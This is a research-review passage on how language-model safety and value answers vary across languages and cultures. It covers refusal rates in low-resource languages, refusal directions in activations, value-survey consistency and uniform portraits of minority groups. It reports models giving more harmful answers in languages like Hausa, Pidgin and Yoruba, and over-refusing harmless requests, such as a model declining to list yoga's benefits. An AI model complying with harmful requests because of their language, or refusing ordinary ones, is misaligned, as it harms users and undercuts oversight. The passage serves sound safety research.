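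Nigerian Pidgin is a harder case because it is a language in its own right, but some models understood it well. Gemini scored 98% for comprehension in both English and Pidgin, and its rate of harmful answers hardly changed. Qwen3 understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost as often in Pidgin as in English, but its harmful answers nearly doubled, so the change was in what it wrote when it did not refuse. Good comprehension did not guarantee that safety carried over. These tests also used temperature zero, so they could not measure how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is resampled.

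The evidence on varieties of English is harder to interpret. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that refusals fell almost to zero when prompts were in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. However, it compared these with prompts in which users stated their identity, so the drop may show only that stating an identity provokes refusals. Measuring the effect of dialect would require a comparison with the same prompts in standard English with no identity stated.

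*Mizan* (2026) describes a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic and civic knowledge on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a perfect score in Modern Standard Arabic but did unexpectedly badly at understanding the dialect. The model had returned empty answers to seven harmless items, with a notice that they violated restrictions on cyber content, and the same seven failed in all three runs. Even asking what the everyday Iraqi word "khosh" means can trigger such a block. The notice suggests that a separate filter may have stopped the answers, in which case the model's own training would not be the cause.

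## How refusal is represented inside models in different languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Hausa, it may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and still not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the internal activity that precedes the answer and compare it between languages.

### A direction and its strength

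At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called its activation. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. Each of its activations is therefore a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, and some directions in that space correspond to properties that a prompt can have more or less of.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction using harmful and harmless prompts. They averaged the activations for each set at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, and subtracted:

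r = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts.

In each of 13 open chat models, one such vector r strongly affected refusal. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction of r describes how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, and its length describes how far apart the two averages are. Cosine similarity compares the directions in two languages. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The share of the English signal that another language retains depends on both direction and length:

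retained share = cosine × (length of r in that language ÷ length of r in English).

If the Hausa r pointed the same way as the English r but were half as long, the retained share would be 50%. If it were at right angles to the English r, the share would be zero, whatever its length.

### Evidence for a shared direction

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper uses PolyRefuse, a set of English prompts machine-translated into 13 languages. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 also lowered compliance with harmful prompts in other languages, to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

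However, harmful and harmless prompts were less cleanly separated outside English. On the silhouette score, where 1 means two compact, distant groups and 0 means overlapping ones, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai and 0.22 in German. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the two groups. But the score predicts behaviour poorly. It was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, although Llama complied with most harmful prompts in Yoruba and with only 3.5% of them in German.

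Before computing r in each language, the team dropped harmful prompts for which the model's first token was unlikely to begin a refusal. This filtering makes a shared direction easier to find. The Yoruba direction therefore reflects only the minority of harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extends the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen 2.5 14B. The refusal direction for Belarusian was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where the experiment measured refusal, but aligned better with it in layers 35 to 40. The best match for Tajik was in layers 20 to 25. Measuring at a single layer can therefore miss a signal at another layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also reports that sharing between languages depends on the model's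 architecture and on the layer, with a peak in the middle of the network.

Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only from 87.9% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The paper treats this as a sign that the English direction has limited effect in Bashkir and Tajik. But much of the difference comes from the languages' different starting compliance rates. In log-odds, compliance fell by about 3.5 in Belarusian, 2.4 in Bashkir and 2.7 in Tajik.

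### Evidence that most of the signal is lost

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much bleaker result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations to produce literal versions, then rewrote these to suit local life and ways of speaking while keeping the harmful intent. The table shows how much of the English signal the literal prompts retained at layer 16 of the models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

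| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve pairs kept less than 10%. In six of them the share was negative, meaning harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction.

These low shares mainly reflect a difference in direction rather than a weak signal, except for Swahili in Llama, where the cosine was 0.46. Dividing each share by its cosine gives the relative length of r, which was between 28% and 60% of the English length. The languages would therefore have retained 28% to 60% of the signal if all these vectors had pointed in the English direction.

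Localising the prompts changed the retained share by at most slightly more than 3 percentage points, so language mattered far more than cultural setting. The vectors for literal and localised prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues interpret this as closeness in meaning, but the similarities compare averages over whole sets of prompts, not individual pairs. Both vectors are also computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, so any difference in topic or style between the harmless prompts and the other prompts makes the two vectors look more alike.

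The models sometimes understood a request and still complied. In one case, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili prompt in fluent Swahili. But the study by Oppong and colleagues is correlational, and it has no comparison language outside Africa to show that its method would find a shared refusal direction where other researchers have found one. They say no suitable language exists for models of this size, but Thai looks like a candidate, since Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 10% of harmful Thai prompts in the PolyRefuse test.

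### Words broken into fragments

Tokenisation could distort these measurements. If the tokeniser splits an Amharic word into many pieces, the model must combine them to represent the word's meaning before it can detect harm. Oppong and colleagues think this probably affected their results, especially in Amharic, where some models produced corrupted script. Tokenisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hausa, which they tested in Latin script, retained no more of the signal than Amharic did.

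Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, measured the effect of fragmentation in Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They trained a classifier on English activations to recognise harmful prompts, then applied it to nine other languages. Its score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt as more harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the classifier scored at least 0.977 in every language on Qwen. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, the score stayed at 0.997 in English but fell to 0.931 in Hindi, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic.

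Languages with more tokens per English word tended to lose more accuracy. Balani and Panda estimate that this fragmentation accounts for about half the link between a language's resources and its loss, but with only nine languages, they could not reliably separate the effects of fragmentation and resources. Hindi fits this explanation poorly, because Qwen used about as many tokens for it as for Amharic (5.3 and 5.2 per English word) but lost much less accuracy in Hindi.

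Translation errors could also have blurred the fine distinctions this test depends on. An automatic check rated the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations about equally good, yet the score fell sharply only in Telugu, to 0.791. That makes poor translation a less likely explanation, although no native speakers checked the prompts.

### Can both findings be true?

Differences in prompt selection explain part of the contradiction. The PolyRefuse directions come from prompts that a model was inclined to refuse, whereas Oppong and colleagues averaged over all their harmful prompts. A model's internal activity when it refuses may be similar in every language, even if most harmful requests in Hausa never produce that activity.

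The best evidence for a shared but weaker signal comes from Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, which reduces the problem that Balani and Panda identified. In a middle layer, the harm direction in five Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English one. Its length was 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English. By the measure that Oppong and colleagues use, the Indian languages retained roughly 53% to 60% of the English signal.

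*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* makes a similar claim for a wider range of languages. It reports tests of three open models in 23 languages, using a direction computed from ten high-resource ones. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most languages, but harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along it.

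This experiment and the one by Oppong and colleagues both tested Qwen 2.5 in Swahili and Amharic, but their results for those languages conflict. If harmful prompts score no higher than harmless ones along a direction, that direction cannot separate them. The choice of harmless prompts may explain the difference, because the 23-language test used ordinary instructions, which Balani and Panda found too easy. The evidence for a shared but weak signal is therefore good for Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, but doubtful for the African languages that Oppong and colleagues tested.

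### How a weaker signal could widen the spread

None of these experiments compared how much a model's answers vary in different languages. A calculation shows what to expect if the signal is shared but weak. Let the margin, m, be the amount by which the signal exceeds what refusal requires, and let the probability of refusal be the logistic function σ(m). Suppose the full English signal is 6 units and refusal requires 2, which leaves a margin of 4. Halving the signal to 3 units reduces the margin to 1. Suppose also that a change of wording can add or subtract 1 unit.

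| Share of English signal | Margin | Probability of refusal | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| 33% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 10% | −1.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.40 |
| 0% | −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

On its own, halving the signal lowers the centre from 0.98 to 0.73, widens the range across wordings from about 4 points to 38, and raises the variance between repeated runs of one prompt from 0.018 to 0.197.

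The spread is widest when about a third of the refusal signal remains, and narrows again as the signal disappears. If retained shares translated directly into margins, models would comply fairly consistently in Hausa and vary more between refusing and complying in languages where the signal is only partly weakened. Zhang and colleagues found higher entropy in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, which is compatible with partial weakening, but they did not measure the signal.

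### What would count against this account

The example assumes that a change of wording shifts the log-odds of refusal by one unit in every language. If the same kinds of rewording shifted them by two units in Hausa and one in English, Hausa would be less stable for a separate reason, and a stronger signal might not fully remove that instability. Larsen's results in English give a little support to the link between signal and stability, since harmful prompts containing obvious danger words such as "bomb" got slightly more consistent responses (a correlation of 0.18).

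A model that still complied after researchers strengthened the signal would also be a problem for the account. In the 23-language test, researchers strengthened the signal in six low-resource languages for prompts that a classifier had flagged as harmful. Prompts with a strengthened signal made up only 6% of the remaining failures in Gemma but 68% in Qwen, so a weak signal cannot be the only cause of Qwen's failures.

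Kompella and Mahajan's work suggests that a failure could also arise between detecting harm and refusing. In Sarvam-30B, the direction for detecting harm was almost at right angles to the later change that produced a refusal. The model also routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, known as experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network, but hardly at all in the last layer. If a model detects harm in the same way in two languages but turns that detection into a refusal differently, a single margin cannot represent the difference.

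Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes prompts that a model refused after some reasoning and complied with after other reasoning, although the outcome hardly varied once a given piece of reasoning was complete. The variation on those prompts arises during the reasoning, so a margin measured at the end of the prompt would miss its source.

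In Yoruba, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. This looks more like a failure to tell them apart than a uniformly weaker refusal signal, which should also reduce refusals of harmless requests. A uniformly weaker signal also does not explain the model in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* that kept refusing harmful prompts outside English but wrongly refused more safe ones.

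Models that are less safe in English are the clearest problem for this account, which predicts that the harm signal is strongest in English. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in Grok and DeepSeek. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives DeepSeek V3.2 a safety score of 0.49 on English prompts and 0.52 on a four-language set that includes the English ones, which implies about 0.53 for the other three languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, which is consistent with large margins in every language. The account could still hold if each language has its own threshold for refusal, but it would then fit almost any pattern unless someone measured the thresholds too. DeepSeek's weights are public, so researchers could check whether its harm signal is weaker in English.

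## Whether models answer value questions consistently across cultures

Questions about abortion or the importance of God have no single right answer, so researchers who test a model's values usually compare its answers with surveys of people in each country. These comparisons show fairly clearly where models' answers are centred, but much less clearly how widely they vary, because the answers also depend on the survey's wording and format.

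### Whose opinions the answers resemble

In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten survey questions and plotted the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) credits them with introducing this method. One axis of the map runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The map places each country by its average answers to questions on topics such as happiness, trust, religion, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The GPT models' answers placed them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

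Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 with twelve models, including three Qwen models from China and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were all in the self-expressive half, and their average position was only 0.4 units from that of the GPT models in the original study.

The individual models varied widely around this average. On the axis from traditional to secular values, they ranged from −1.72 (GPT-4o mini) to 3.96 (Qwen 2.5 3B), even though their average of 0.59 was close to the original study's 0.50. The replication is therefore better evidence that the models share a lean towards self-expression than that they share a position on both axes. It also used only English prompts, so it can't show how the Qwen models would score in Chinese.

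Some of the lean towards American opinion comes from post-training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after post-training on 245 survey questions answered by people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before post-training, but 3.5 points closer to Americans' in the chat version. Post-training also widened the American lead over Jordan from 0.3 to 4.5 points and over China from 1.4 to 3.1, but hardly changed the comparison with Germany and Australia. These shifts are modest, but the other models in the study moved in the same direction.

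Post-training did not change the answers to all opinion questions, however. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind a chat model called Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ratings in a 2023 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.85). Yet the chat model trained with this reward model did not reproduce the ranking, and its answers stayed close to those of other models built on the same pretrained model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training did not include questions like these, so the model kept its pretrained behaviour.

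Newer models still match public opinion in some countries much better than in others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) had eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, write out a percentage for each option on 144 questions. It compared these percentages with survey results from 66 countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and Chile but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar.

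Part of that gap arises because countries whose opinions are close to the world average are easier to match. Liu and colleagues allow for this by scoring the world average's match with each country in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the world average did, but it did worse than the world average for most countries, including Chile, and especially for Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. The language of the question also mattered, as asking in Chinese instead of English raised the models' average match with China from 0.81 to 0.84.

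Models show the same lean when they give advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini responded to ten personal dilemmas for users in ten countries. On average, their responses were more individualist than the values people in those countries report. The gap averaged 0.76 and was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the responses were less individualist than people's reported values, with a gap of −0.43. Using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but hardly affected GPT-5.4's.

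### How much the answers vary

All these comparisons assume that a model has a position to measure. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested that assumption in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, with fairly reassuring results. They measured whether answers were consistent across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

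Moore and colleagues scored inconsistency from 0, for identical answers, to 0.46, for a complete switch between two options. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. On related questions about topics in American politics and society, for example, Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants.

The scoring favours the models, though, because it uses the probabilities they assign to each option, whereas a person picks one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another. Its preferred answer has switched, but its inconsistency score is only 0.07. A drop from 95% to 5% would score 0.38, and a person who switched from yes to no would score 0.46.

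The same arithmetic complicates another of the paper's findings, that base models are more consistent than the fine-tuned models built on them. On related questions, the base version of Llama 3 70B had an inconsistency score of 0.12. Fine-tuned Llama 3 was more consistent than the base model only when questions were reworded. (The paper states the reverse in one sentence, but the rest of that sentence and a figure caption show that this is a slip.) A base model that gives each option a probability close to one half will look consistent even though it favours neither. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the models more decisive, which raises the score whenever they change their answer, so the finding is weak evidence that post-training destabilises a model's values.

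Consistency also depended on the topic. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, whereas its base model scored roughly 0.2 and 0.1. The human participants' consistency varied similarly across topics. Llama 3 was also more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, though for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. Comparing consistency between cultures therefore requires topics that are equally contentious in each. Otherwise, a model could look less stable in one country because the test included more topics that are controversial there.

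Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different method. They prompted three Gemma and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying a group of people, for instance ten at random, on topics from the World Values Survey, and calculated the share of imagined replies in favour. They measured self-consistency as the correlation between these shares across varied prompts on the same topics. The models scored below the human range of 0.66 to 0.84.

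That human range comes from repeatedly resampling each country's survey respondents and correlating the results, not from asking people the same question twice. Chance alone keeps such a correlation below 1. Suppose a model drew ten imaginary people at random from a stable population, then did so again. If support for the various topics ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, the two sets of answers would correlate at 0.83. The correlation would fall to 0.36 if support ranged evenly from only 30% to 70%, because the real differences between topics would be small compared with the random variation between draws. A model could therefore score low because it presents most topics as moderately contested, even if its underlying estimate of opinion never changed.

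Self-consistency predicted a model's match with national opinion better than language skill did. The regression coefficient for self-consistency was 0.62, while those for language skill in the OpenAI models ranged from 0.11 in English to −0.19 in Dutch. Part of the link between self-consistency and the match with opinion is arithmetic, because noise limits how strongly a model's answers can correlate with anything. If two sets of a model's answers correlate at 0.36, either set can be expected to correlate with a fixed set of survey results at no more than 0.6, the square root of 0.36. Less noise would improve the measured match without changing where the model's answers are centred. Rystrøm and colleagues give a similar warning about apparent gains in alignment.

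Small changes of format can also affect models' answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four ordered options. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

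This comparison makes the shifts look larger than they are. National averages differ much less than individuals do, and 0.114 is only about a third of one step on a four-point scale. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) points out that people's answers also change with the framing and order of questions. It would be better to compare the shifts with how much the same format changes affect human respondents' answers. Still, if reversing the options changes a model's answers by more than two countries differ, a test with a single format can't establish which country the model resembles.

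Khan and colleagues found similar effects in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated their preference between them. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects below 0.09 on ratings that ran from −1 to 1. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks. But asking for reasons is hardly a trivial change of format, because a model that first works through the letters has more to base its rating on.

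Nguyen and Ahmad tried to define when such variation is too large for a measured position to mean much. For model m and question q, their noise-to-signal ratio is

NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q).

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten repeated runs, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, and 2 in 14 of them.

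Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations of the two noise sources, σ_seed and σ_prompt, as a cautious upper bound. If the sources are independent, their variances add instead, so some of the 49 cases might fall below 1 under that formula. For example, if σ_seed is 0.5, σ_prompt is 1.0 and σ_culture is 1.2, adding the standard deviations gives a ratio of 1.25, while adding the variances gives a combined standard deviation of 1.12 and a ratio of 0.93.

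The denominator is a bigger problem because σ_culture, despite its name, measures differences between models, not between countries. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer to a question, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio could be very large. A high ratio means that a single answer is a poor way to tell models apart. The models could still have a real lean towards self-expression, especially as Nguyen and Ahmad's map positions are averages over ten wordings.

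Their results on tone are easier to interpret. Changing the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by no more than 0.11. Larger models were not reliably more stable. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o mini's did so on only two. Asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other wordings, but many of these changes must have been small, because the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

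### Whether the variation grows where data is thin

Variation of this kind must be greater in underrepresented contexts to support the claim that thin data makes alignment less stable. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, Khan and colleagues did not compare languages, and the four languages that Moore and colleagues used all have plenty of text.

Rystrøm and colleagues come closer to testing this. They report lower self-consistency in Danish, Dutch and Portuguese than in English, as the theory predicts, since Gemma's instruction data is mostly English. But these three languages are European and well supported, and some of the drop may come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which judged whether each imagined reply was in favour.

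Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as less robust for the countries it matches poorly, because its match with them has a larger standard deviation. That standard deviation is across questions, so it means the model came close to Egyptian opinion on some questions and far from it on others. The model might still give the same answers every time it is asked.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of languages, in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They wrote 460 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and machine-translated them into 107 languages. From 19 models' choices, they calculated how often each model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over those of lower status. They measured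 misalignment in each language as the distance between these six rates and those of human respondents in countries where the language is spoken, on a scale from 0 to 2.45.

For most models, misalignment had almost no correlation with a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish, 0.58 in Icelandic and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues conclude that models are not more misaligned in low-resource languages, but the number of speakers is a poor measure of a language's resources. Hausa, for example, has far more speakers than Icelandic but is low-resource.

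Erratic behaviour can also improve a model's misalignment score. Suppose people favour one side 70% of the time on all six dimensions. A model that always favours that side has a misalignment of 0.73, while one that chooses at random has a misalignment of only 0.49. In the study, GPT-4o mini was the most misaligned model largely because it made the same choice almost every time. If a model understood a language so poorly that it guessed, its score might well improve. Llama 3.1 70B spared animals more often in a group of languages that includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, whereas in most other languages it always spared the humans. This could mean that the model's preferences are centred differently in those languages, or that it was confused.

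Jin and colleagues also tested whether rewording a dilemma changes a model's choice. They gave Llama 3 8B and 70B five rewordings of each dilemma in 14 languages, including English, French, Khmer, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Uyghur. At least four of the five produced the same choice in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from random choices. This kind of test could settle whether models are less stable in languages with little training data, but the headline results pool the languages. An average of 76% could mean 76% in every language, or 90% in half of them and 62% in the other half. Only the second pattern would support the idea that scarce data makes models less stable, so the figures for individual languages matter more here than the average.

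In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages. They treated English, Chinese and Spanish as higher-resource and Indonesian, Persian, Korean, Arabic and Greek as lower-resource. The table shows how well each model's answers agreed between the languages in each group, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the last two columns, the prompt also gave the model a nationality, and the figures are averages over eight nationalities.

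| Model | Higher-resource | Lower-resource | Higher-resource, nationality given | Lower-resource, nationality given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Each of the three models gave answers that agreed less between lower-resource languages than between higher-resource ones. If a prompt gives no nationality, some disagreement is reasonable, since someone who asks in Persian about a typical breakfast probably wants a different answer from someone who asks in Greek. Stating a nationality should remove that reason, but the gap between the groups remained. The gap is clear for Qwen but could be chance for Llama and Gemma, because each figure has a standard error of up to about 0.04. Poor translation could also lower agreement in some languages.

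These are still gaps between languages, but variation in a model's answers within each language could produce the same figures. Suppose that on a question with four options, a model gives the same most common answer 70% of the time in both Persian and Greek, and each of the others 10% of the time. A Persian answer and a Greek answer will then match only 52% of the time, which is also how often two Persian answers will match.

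### Whether the survey format creates the variation

Some of the instability may be an artefact of surveys that force a model to choose when it has no preference. Earlier research found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, the model chose it every time, and the ranking disappeared.

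The neutral answer is not necessarily more accurate, though. Post-training may have taught the model to answer that all lives are equal, and a model that gives this answer in a survey could still favour some people over others when it ranks job applicants or writes advice. The example does show that a forced choice can make a very slight tendency look like a preference. A change of wording can also reverse a slight tendency more easily than a strong one.

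*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) offers some evidence that the format is responsible for the inconsistency. Rewording moderately affected how models rated their own values on a questionnaire, but had little effect on their choices between actions that expressed different values. Changing the temperature did not significantly affect the choices of the four models tested this way. But these comparisons use averages and overall distributions, which can stay the same while many individual choices change.

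Other results suggest that dropping multiple choice would not solve the problem. Moore and colleagues found that most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers. On related questions, Yi was 27% more consistent in multiple choice than in open-ended answers, and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57% more consistent, but Llama 2 was more consistent in open-ended answers. Llama 3 classified which side each open-ended answer took, so its mistakes may explain some of the difference. The hiring task also produced large shifts, without asking models about their values.

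Refusals are a separate problem. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT refused the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish cultures, so leaving them out defeats much of the survey's purpose. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the original question about how important God is. The reworded question had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45 and was the least reliable of the ten. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

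The forced-choice format is less of a concern for comparisons between languages. It might exaggerate instability everywhere, but if both languages use the same format, it can't explain why a model varies more in Yoruba than in English unless the format confuses the model more in Yoruba. That could happen if, for example, the model had seen few multiple-choice questions in Yoruba.

### Whether the answers hang together

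Consistency between wordings is a limited test, because people's opinions on different questions are also related. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in public life is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested whether models' answers show the same connections. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. Libovický treated each run through the questionnaire as one respondent and calculated how strongly the answers to every pair of questions correlated across runs. The paper's "self-correlation distance" measures how much these correlations differ from those among human respondents in six countries.

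The distance between two countries' respondents, measured by how their opinions related to one another, ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The distance between models and people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. Even Iranians and Americans therefore resembled each other more closely on this measure than any of the models resembled people.

A model could match people's average answers well and still match them poorly on this measure. When Mistral 7B gave reasons before answering and its answers were randomly sampled, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as some Western countries' averages are to each other. Yet its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, and its answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

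Libovický concludes that all the models are more rigid than people, but the results for the United States are mixed. The correlations between answers were clearly stronger than in the American data in four of the eight combinations of model and prompt, about as strong in two, and weaker in the other two. The models' opinions were correlated differently from people's, but not always more strongly. The method may also have strengthened the correlations, because the models answered all the questions in one conversation and could base later answers on earlier ones.

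Sampling had a large effect on the measured centre too. With reasoning, Mistral's average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022 when its answers were sampled, but 0.188 under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. By comparison, the largest difference between any two of the countries was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. A study that uses one greedy answer per question could therefore report a displaced centre that users at normal settings would rarely encounter. Libovický estimates that a stable average takes about 100 samples, whereas many earlier studies took between one and ten.

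Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from particular countries, and the models' answers were about six times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With prompts optimised on real survey responses, they were still about twice as far. Moore and colleagues found that naming a relevant value, such as "universalism", in a question often influenced the answer less than naming an unrelated one. A model can therefore repeat an answer reliably without having the organised set of values that surveys assume respondents have.

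## When underrepresented groups get more uniform answers

When researchers ask models to describe less represented groups, or to answer as their members, the answers usually vary less than real people's, and sometimes less than the models' answers for dominant groups. We might expect the answers to vary more if sparse data makes a model erratic.

### Portraits that resemble one another

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts per group in each of 13 formats, such as a biography or a funny story. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between the embeddings of each pair of texts from the same prompt. Texts about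 African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.04 standard deviations more alike than texts about men.

These differences are modest. If the similarities were normally distributed, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. The racial differences held under six other measures of similarity, and shared subject matter explained only part of them. The texts about minorities dealt more often with hardship, but they were still more alike when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things.

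Newer models show much the same pattern. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, 200 writing prompts about Black and White men and women. Stories about Black characters were more alike than stories about White characters in five of the models, and stories about women were more alike than stories about men, also in five. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that self-descriptions by non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied than those of other groups. Its scores are rescaled separately for each model, so they show how the groups rank but not how far apart they are.

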